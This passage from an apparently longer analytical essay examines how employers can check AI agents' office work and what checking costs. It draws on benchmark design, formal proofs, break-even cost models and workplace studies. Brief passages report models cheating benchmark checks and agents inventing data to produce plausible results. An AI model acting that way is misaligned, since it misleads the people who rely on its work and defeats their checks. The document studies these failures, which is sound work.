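Upwork did not give agents a second attempt without feedback, so it is unclear how much the comments helped. If every job had been equally hard, a fresh attempt without comments would have succeeded on 39.8% of the jobs Claude had failed, and on about 20% of those the other two models had failed. These rates are all higher than those achieved with feedback. Real retries would succeed less often because jobs differ in difficulty, but these results alone can't show that feedback did better than a fresh attempt. The FinBalance tests compared the two, and feedback repaired far more answers than extra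 drafts did.

All the reviewers had top ratings on Upwork, so a less experienced reviewer might help less. But the agents were at a disadvantage because they had no web search or other tools, and a reviewer's comments can't make up for that. One sample job asked for marketing contacts at American app companies, and the agent failed it both alone and with an expert's guidance. Anyone could check such a list, but an agent that can't search the web will struggle to compile one.

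### Building a new check

Sometimes people can create a check where none existed. Zapier's benchmark does this for office work. Shepard and Salimans include a task only if it changes some data and a program can decide whether the change is right. If a task requires a judgement, such as how promising a customer is, the agent must record its decision in a fixed field instead of explaining it in prose. They also trained models on the tasks to see how the models would cheat, then tightened the checks. Some checks cover actions the agent should not take, so it can't pass by emailing everyone in the company.

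Most of these checks still rely on a known right answer, but some rules hold whatever the answer is. *Work Agents* (2026) lists other office benchmarks with automatic grading, including EnterpriseOps-Gym, which checks whether an agent has broken a database's consistency rules or caused side effects. An employer could write rules like these in advance. For example, no invoice should be paid twice, and every row in an old customer list should appear exactly once in the new one.

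A formal proof can show that a program meets its *formal specification* for every input the specification covers, whereas a test suite tries only a sample. The specification states what the program must do in a language precise enough for a computer to reason about. Software such as Lean can check every step of the proof, so it doesn't matter whether a person or an unreliable model wrote it.

Such proofs used to take a great deal of work. Proving that seL4, the core of an operating system, was correct took 20 person-years. In October 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had written checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries in a project with the company Theorem (*LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale*). Mathematics is changing in a similar way. OpenAI posted 722 AI-written manuscripts that month, and about 45% came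 with proof code that a computer can check, according to the Xena Project, a blog about computer-checked mathematics.

A proof shows only that the specification holds. Suppose a programmer specifies that a sorting program must return a list in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets that specification, and a computer would accept the proof. The programmer also has to specify that the output contains the same items as the input. In mathematics, somebody has to confirm that the formal statement means the same thing as the theorem in the paper.

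A proof can be useful even if it is narrow. In one of Anthropic's examples, a proof shows that certain test programs built with a library for RISC-V, a type of processor, can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time, and only inputs up to a certain size. The proof rules out a serious kind of fault, but the programs could still produce wrong results.

### Which office work could have such checks?

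The best candidates are jobs where someone can state what would make the result wrong before seeing it. The table gives some possibilities.

| Work | What a program could check or prove | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll software | Pay follows the written rules for every combination of hours and grade | The hours, or the rules themselves |
| Paying invoices | Each payment matches one approved order and one delivery | Whether the firm needed the goods |
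| Moving customer records | Every record arrives once, with its contents unchanged | Errors already in the old records |
| Reviewing contracts | The review covers every clause and quotes it exactly | The interpretation of the clause |
| Writing a strategy memo | The figures match their sources | The advice |

Checks further down the table cover less of what the employer cares about. A payroll department could rely on a proof for most of its calculations. A program that confirms a memo's figures saves someone a dull task, but a reader still has to judge the main question.

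Firms could also make some work easier to check by changing how they record it. The agent at the law firm correctly reported that two totals agreed, but even a formal proof of that would not have revealed the $23,500 error, because the error did not affect either total. Suppose the firm had required someone to record, whenever it signed an agreement, which costs the client would repay. A program could then have compared every bill with that record and found the contract lawyers' fees in the wrong account. Someone would still have had to read the addendum and fill in the record correctly.

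## What checking costs an employer

Checking an agent's work can cost more than having a person do the work. This depends on what the person, the agent and the check cost, and on how often the agent gets the work right.

### A break-even rule

Suppose a person does a task for w, an agent attempts it for a, and a reliable check of the attempt costs v. The agent succeeds with probability p. When the check finds a failure, the person does the task from scratch. The employer pays a + v every time, plus w on the tasks that fail, so delegating is cheaper than using the person from the start when

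a + v + (1 − p)w < w, which simplifies to a + v < pw.

Delegating a task to an agent saves money only if the attempt and the check together cost less than the human work the agent saves on average. Suppose a person costs $400 per task, an attempt by the agent costs $20, and the agent succeeds half the time, saving an average of $200 of human work per task. If a check costs $100, delegating costs $320 on average, which is less than the person's $400. If a check costs $200, delegating costs $420, which is more than the person costs, even though the attempt itself costs only a twentieth as much.

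Even if attempts were free, the most the employer could afford to spend on a check would rise only from $180 to $200. Raising the success rate to 90% instead would lift it to $340. Time spent briefing the agent is also a cost, and $80 of it would wipe out the employer's saving with the $100 check. The rule may also explain why the findings Dube described are unreleased, if checking a finding costs more than the finding is likely to be worth.

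The figures so far assume a perfect check. Now suppose that the check sometimes passes bad work, and that each missed error costs the firm $5,000. If the $100 check passes 3% of bad work, delegating costs $389 on average. At 5% it costs $435, which is more than having the person do the job. A much cheaper check can raise the total cost if it misses more errors. A $1 model judge that passed 12% of bad work, roughly the minimum share of GPT-5.5's bad work that the Center for AI Safety's judge passed, would bring the average cost to $497.

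### Doing without a check

The employer can also skip the check and accept the losses. If the agent is right 95% of the time, an unchecked task costs $20 plus an expected loss of $250, for a total of $270, so delegating saves money. At a 90% success rate, the total rises to $520 and delegating no longer saves money. The break-even success rate is 92.4%.

| Agent's success rate | No check | Reliable $100 check | Person |
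|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $2,520 | $320 | $400 |
| 90% | $520 | $160 | $400 |
| 95% | $270 | $140 | $400 |
| 99% | $70 | $124 | $400 |

In the bottom row, the check costs more than the errors it would catch. A firm that delegated 10,000 of these tasks without checking would lose $500,000 to about 100 errors, but checking every task would cost $1 million. Employers may therefore stop checking well before agents stop making mistakes, though this depends heavily on how much each error costs. If an error cost $50,000, the 99% agent would cost $520 a task without a check, and checking would be worthwhile again.

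The table understates the cost of using a person because it assumes they never make a mistake. If the person made a $5,000 error in 3% of cases, the real cost of using them would be $550, and even the unchecked agent that is right 90% of the time would be slightly cheaper.

An employer also has to measure the agent's success rate. It takes about 200 checked results to tell with reasonable confidence whether an agent succeeds 95% of the time or 90%. At $100 per check, that costs about $20,000, and the employer may have to repeat the test for a new model.

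### The measurability gap

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend this kind of comparison to a whole economy. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do.) They give each task i two costs. The *cost to automate* is

c_A(i) = H(i) / (K_C × (A + K_IP)),

where H(i) stands for how much information someone would have to measure to do the task, K_C is computing power, A is public knowledge and K_IP is private data. More computing power or knowledge makes every task cheaper to automate. The *cost to verify* is

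c_H(i) = w × t(i) / S,

where w is the wage of the expert who checks the work, S is that expert's experience, and t(i) is how long the truth about the result takes to come out. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while a bad venture-capital investment can take years. Experience lowers the cost because an expert can often foresee the outcome. But experts charge for their experience, and one with twice the experience and three times the wage makes the check 50% more expensive.

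Firms automate a task when c_A is below what a person would cost, and they can afford to check the work when c_H is below a budget, B. These two conditions divide work into four kinds. The examples in the table are only illustrations.

| | Affordable to check | Too expensive to check |
|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | Safe industrial zone: code with good tests | Runaway risk zone: a plausible strategy memo |
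| **Expensive to automate** | Human artisan zone: a 3D model of a ring | Pure tacit zone: winning a wary client's trust |

The *measurability gap* is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate minus the share that people can afford to check, or Δm = m_A − m_H. As Catalini and colleagues point out, the gap can understate the runaway risk zone, which is the share of tasks that are cheap to automate but too expensive to check. Suppose 70% of tasks are cheap to automate and people can afford to check 50%, so the gap is 20 points. If only 40% of tasks meet both conditions, the runaway risk zone contains 30% of tasks, because some of the checkable tasks are ones that agents can't do cheaply. Catalini and colleagues count only the tasks that meet both conditions, which they call the *verifiable share*, as reliably productive.

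Catalini and colleagues predict that the gap will widen. More computing power pushes m_A towards 100%, while checking still depends on people's experience, which can shrink. In their model, experience grows with the hours people spend on routine work or deliberate practice, and fades at a constant rate. If AI took over half of the work that juniors learn from, and nothing replaced it, experience would eventually halve. At a given wage, checking would then cost twice as much. They call this the "missing junior loop".

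The formula from Catalini and colleagues seems to give too much weight to delay when an expert can judge the work by reading it. A lawyer might check a clause in ten minutes, although a dispute over it could take five years to arise. The formula counts the whole wait as a cost because the checker is responsible for any undetected error until then. A ten-year wait therefore costs twice as much as a five-year one, even if the lawyer reads the same clause with the same care.

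### If machines do the checking

The gap widens mainly because, in the formulas, computing power lowers the cost to automate but doesn't appear in the cost to verify. Catalini and colleagues partly build this in by definition. Once a machine can carry out a check, as with a software test, they reclassify it as execution, so only the checks that people have to do still count as checking. Their model therefore shows what happens if a large part of checking stays human, but it can't show that this will be the case.

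They consider firms that use AI to check AI. They assume that the agent and its checker share blind spots, and they add a large penalty that makes the agents' work drift further from what people want. More work then appears verified while its real quality falls. Model judges do tend to miss the same errors, but the size of the penalty is an assumption. The penalty also has little bearing on a check like Lean's, which doesn't rely on a language model's opinion.

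Suppose machines could check most office work reliably for $1. In the earlier example, delegating would then pay at any success rate above about 5%. Agents could also use the check while working, which would raise the success rate. More computing power would shrink the runaway risk zone instead of enlarging it. The remaining limits would be the agents' ability to do the work, the employer's ability to explain what it wants done, and liability.

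### Saying what is wanted

Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, takes up the problem of explaining the work. Liang treats a task as E separate decisions. A share ν of them are "novel", which means that the agent can't reliably predict what the employer would want. Human effort is then

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E,

where the last three terms in the brackets are the effort per decision of verifying the work, correcting it, and dividing it into pieces the agent can handle. Twice as long a task needs twice the human effort. A better agent reduces the effort per decision, but the total still grows with the task. Liang calls this "essentially bookkeeping", because the assumptions already contain the result.

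The table compares two agents from Liang's simulations on tasks where 30% of decisions are novel. Effort is per decision, and specifying one novel decision counts as 1. The breakdown follows from Liang's settings.

| Human effort | Ordinary agent | More capable agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specifying | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Checking | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Correcting | 0.49 | 0.04 |
| Total | 0.84 | 0.36 |

With the better agent, specifying takes more than four-fifths of the remaining effort. But Liang kept the novel share at 30% for both agents, and a more capable agent with access to the firm's records would probably guess more of what its employer wanted. In a separate simulation, an agent that could infer 90% of its instructions needed only 0.15 units of effort per decision.

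Liang is less consistent about what a good check would save. Liang argues that it reduces checking and correcting but not specifying, since knowing whether an answer is right doesn't tell anyone what the right answer is. Yet in Liang's formula for checkable work, an automatic check reduces specifying too. With 30% of decisions novel, human effort per decision falls from 0.37 with no automatic check to 0.08 with a perfect one, a 78% reduction. If the check didn't reduce specifying, effort would fall only to 0.32, a 14% reduction.

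How much of the work of specifying a task an employer avoids probably depends on where the check comes from. An agent rebuilding an existing program can discover most of what it needs by running the original, so nobody has to spell it out. When an employer has to write the tests, as Carlini often did for the C compiler, much of the work of specifying the program goes into writing them.

Liang also lists ways the framework could fail. A single instruction, such as a rule about house style, can settle hundreds of later decisions. An agent might also learn the employer's preferences as it worked, so that new decisions became rarer and human effort grew only with the logarithm of the task's length. Liang thinks this is the most likely way the framework could be wrong. On the other hand, some employers don't know what they want until they see a draft, and they would have to stay involved throughout.

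### One check for several steps

An employer doesn't have to check every step. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, set out the full version of the theory that DeLong quoted alongside Dube's post. A firm can let AI do several consecutive steps and have a person look only at the last result. If the person takes time t to prompt the AI and check that result, and the steps succeed with probabilities q₁, q₂ and so on, the expected human time is

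t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ),

because the person has to repeat the whole chain until it comes out right. They give an example with three steps.

| Step | Time for a person to do it | Time to prompt and check AI once | AI's chance of success | Expected time using AI for this step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| 2 | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm chooses the faster method for each step, a person does the first two and AI does the third, for a total of 35.4. If AI does all three and the firm checks only the final result, the total is 4 / (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9), or 15.6. AI then does the second step even though a person is about twice as efficient at it, because checking only the final result saves the firm from doing or checking the time-consuming first step.

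The chain succeeds only about once in four attempts, so the saving depends on the last check being quick and catching errors from any of the steps. If a thorough check took more than about 9 units of time instead of 4, the firm would do better to handle the steps separately. Demirer and colleagues note that checking might take longer for longer chains, and that chaining would still help if the extra time was less than the added step would take on its own. They don't allow for a final check that misses errors, as the comparison of totals did at the law firm.

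The order of the steps also affects whether AI saves time. Demirer and colleagues describe a job with two steps that are easy for AI and two that are hard. When the steps alternate, the firm uses no AI and the job takes 28 units of time. When the easy steps are next to each other, one check covers both and the job takes 24.2. Giving AI both adjacent steps saves time only if its chance of success on each is above 61%. An improvement from 40% to 60% would therefore save the firm no time, but a further rise to 70% would lead it to reorganise the work. Firms could see little benefit from several new models and then change quickly.

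To test the theory, Demirer and colleagues used about 18,000 tasks from the O\*NET catalogue of occupations. They combined other researchers' judgements of which tasks AI could speed up with Anthropic's data on what people use Claude for. O\*NET doesn't record the order of tasks, so they had GPT-5-mini suggest one. They also used 525 groups of business processes, such as procurement, for which practitioners had written down the order.

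AI did consecutive steps more often than expected by chance, but the chains were short, averaging 1.45 steps in the occupations and 1.16 in the business processes. AI was more likely to do a task if it did the one immediately before or after. After controlling for the kind of work, each adjacent task done by AI was associated with a 4 to 6 percentage point increase in that likelihood. Tasks two places away made no clear difference.

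The third test was whether AI did less of a job when the steps suited to it were scattered. This effect appeared in the business processes but was not detectable in the occupations. Demirer and colleagues think it was easier to see in the business processes because the order of the steps was recorded. That is plausible, but those processes also cover a narrower range of work.

The paper stresses that these are associations, and none of its tests measures what checking costs. AI might do neighbouring steps because they involve the same documents or similar skills. The results are consistent with firms trying to reduce checking, but also with firms trying to avoid moving files back and forth.

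### What happened when people used AI at work

Wang, Shao and colleagues observed the extra checking directly in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025). They hired 48 freelancers to do 16 tasks in data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and recorded their screens, keystrokes and mouse clicks. The freelancers could use any tools they liked, and about a quarter of the recorded activities involved AI.

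People who used AI to help with particular steps of their usual method worked 24.3% faster. When they used it to automate the work, they were 17.7% slower, largely because of the time they spent verifying and debugging. They did not break even, because checking and repair took more time than the AI saved.

Wang and colleagues also had agents do the tasks alone, which took at least 88% less time and cost at least 90% less than having people do them. But the agents' work was worse, and they sometimes invented data to produce a plausible result. An agent that couldn't read the files a user had supplied, for example, might find different ones. A checker who looked only at the finished document could easily miss that.

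The freelancers in the study chose when to use AI, so those who automated may have had different tasks or habits from those who didn't. The study also had only three people per task, and its tools date from 2025. Better agents have probably reduced the debugging since then, but not necessarily the checking.

More recent evidence comes from *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026), the company's study of its own staff. By August 2026, Anthropic's interactive agents were working six hours for every hour its employees worked. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced, so staff build tools to monitor the agents instead. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, reports that employees spend about 22% of their time managing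 agents, more than double the share a year earlier. Employees presumably leave much of the output unread.

Agents also lose time waiting for human attention. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that 80% of the delays in Claude sessions at Anthropic came from agents waiting for a person. Some of these agents may have needed an answer to a question rather than a review, so the figure may include the work of specifying a task, which Liang describes, as well as the work of checking it.

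In November, Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) reported on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude. The companies said that the most valuable uses often meant reorganising roles around AI. *AI's job impact is showing up in the hiring plan* (Neely, 2026) reported that two-thirds of the companies were hiring less because of AI, and only two described someone losing a job because the company had eliminated the position. Most of the reductions in hiring came from companies that expected to grow without adding the staff they would otherwise have needed.

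After one company gave an agent the job of checking documents against its approval rules, it cut the number of reviewers it planned to hire by more than 90%. Catalini and colleagues could reply that a check against written rules is measurable and so counts as execution, but most people would call the reviewers' work checking.

At other companies, employees shifted the work of checking onto colleagues. Huxiu's *A社曝光了一份AI整顿职场魔幻实录，请甩给你那位沉迷AI提效的老板* (2026) describes "Claude grenades" from the same interviews, such as seven pages of AI-written instructions that an employee sent to the IT team. The sender saved time, but colleagues had to spend time working out what the document meant. A firm that measured only the sender's output would conclude that AI had made its staff more productive.

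Anthropic had an interest in the answers because it sells Claude. It interviewed its own customers, so the sample was unlikely to include companies that had tried Claude and given it up. *AI Isn't Firing People Yet* (Faisal, 2026) notes that the interviewers chose companies for their variety and don't treat them as representative. Outside researchers quoted by the Guardian had already questioned the motives and framing of Anthropic's October report on its own staff.

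None of these studies isolates the effect of checkability on adoption or jobs. Catalini and colleagues cite Brynjolfsson and co-authors, who found a 16% relative fall in employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in occupations exposed to AI. The fall was concentrated in occupations where people mostly used AI to automate work rather than to assist with it. That fits the idea that firms automate what they can check, but AI may instead do better work in those occupations. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to compare tasks that agents do equally well but that cost very different amounts to check, and see which ones firms hand over.

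### Who answers for the work

Even if an agent's work is correct, someone may still have to take responsibility for it. A client usually can't tell whether a tax return is correct. An accountant's signature means that someone with a licence and insurance accepts the consequences if it is wrong. That promise has value even if the return turns out to be correct, just as fire insurance has value even if the house never burns down. An agent has no money or licence to lose, so its developer, the employer or a professional has to make the promise.

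Yuvaraj (2025), in *The Verification-Value Paradox*, argues that lawyers must check AI's output by hand because of their duties to act with honesty and integrity and not to mislead the court. The more work they give to AI, the more they have to check, so Yuvaraj concludes that the net value to lawyers is often negligible. Some lawyers evidently skip the checking or do it badly. According to Law360's *Attys Can Curb AI Error Fallout With Candor, Accountability*, every month another lawyer finds an AI-invented error in a court filing.

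Yuvaraj's duty rules out the bottom row of the earlier table, where a firm with a 99% reliable agent saves money by not checking. But the agent can still save money when checking is compulsory. Even if checking took $200 of a lawyer's time, delegating the $400 task would cost $224. The net value is negligible only when checking costs nearly as much as doing the work. Checking that a brief has left out no important case may cost that much, since the lawyer would have to repeat much of the search. But checking that ten cited cases exist and support the argument is usually much quicker than finding them.

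Liability also affects employers who have no such duty, because they may not bear the whole loss from an error. If an error costs $5,000, the unchecked agent that is right 90% of the time has a full expected cost of $520. But if the firm has to pay only $1,000 of that loss, its own expected cost is $120, well below the person's $400, and customers or the public bear the rest. Catalini and colleagues warn that this makes it "privately rational" for firms to use agents whose work nobody has checked. They want liability rules that make firms pay for such losses.

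They also expect companies to sell insured results instead of software. If 1% of tasks each caused a $5,000 loss, an insurer would have to charge at least $50 per task to cover its claims, which is less than the $100 check. But the insurer would need to know the error rate, and someone would have to check enough work to measure it. Ordinary insurance also relies on most customers not having accidents at the same time. If thousands of firms use the same model and it misreads a new tax rule, they could all file claims at once.

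A rule that a person must sign the work doesn't necessarily protect many jobs. If a controller can check ten reconciliations in the time it once took to prepare one, the firm may still need the controller but stop hiring the bookkeepers who used to prepare them. It would then have to find another way to train the next controller. Huxiu reports that law firms in Anthropic's interviews now have junior and senior lawyers review AI drafts together, so the juniors can learn the judgement they once picked up by writing the drafts.
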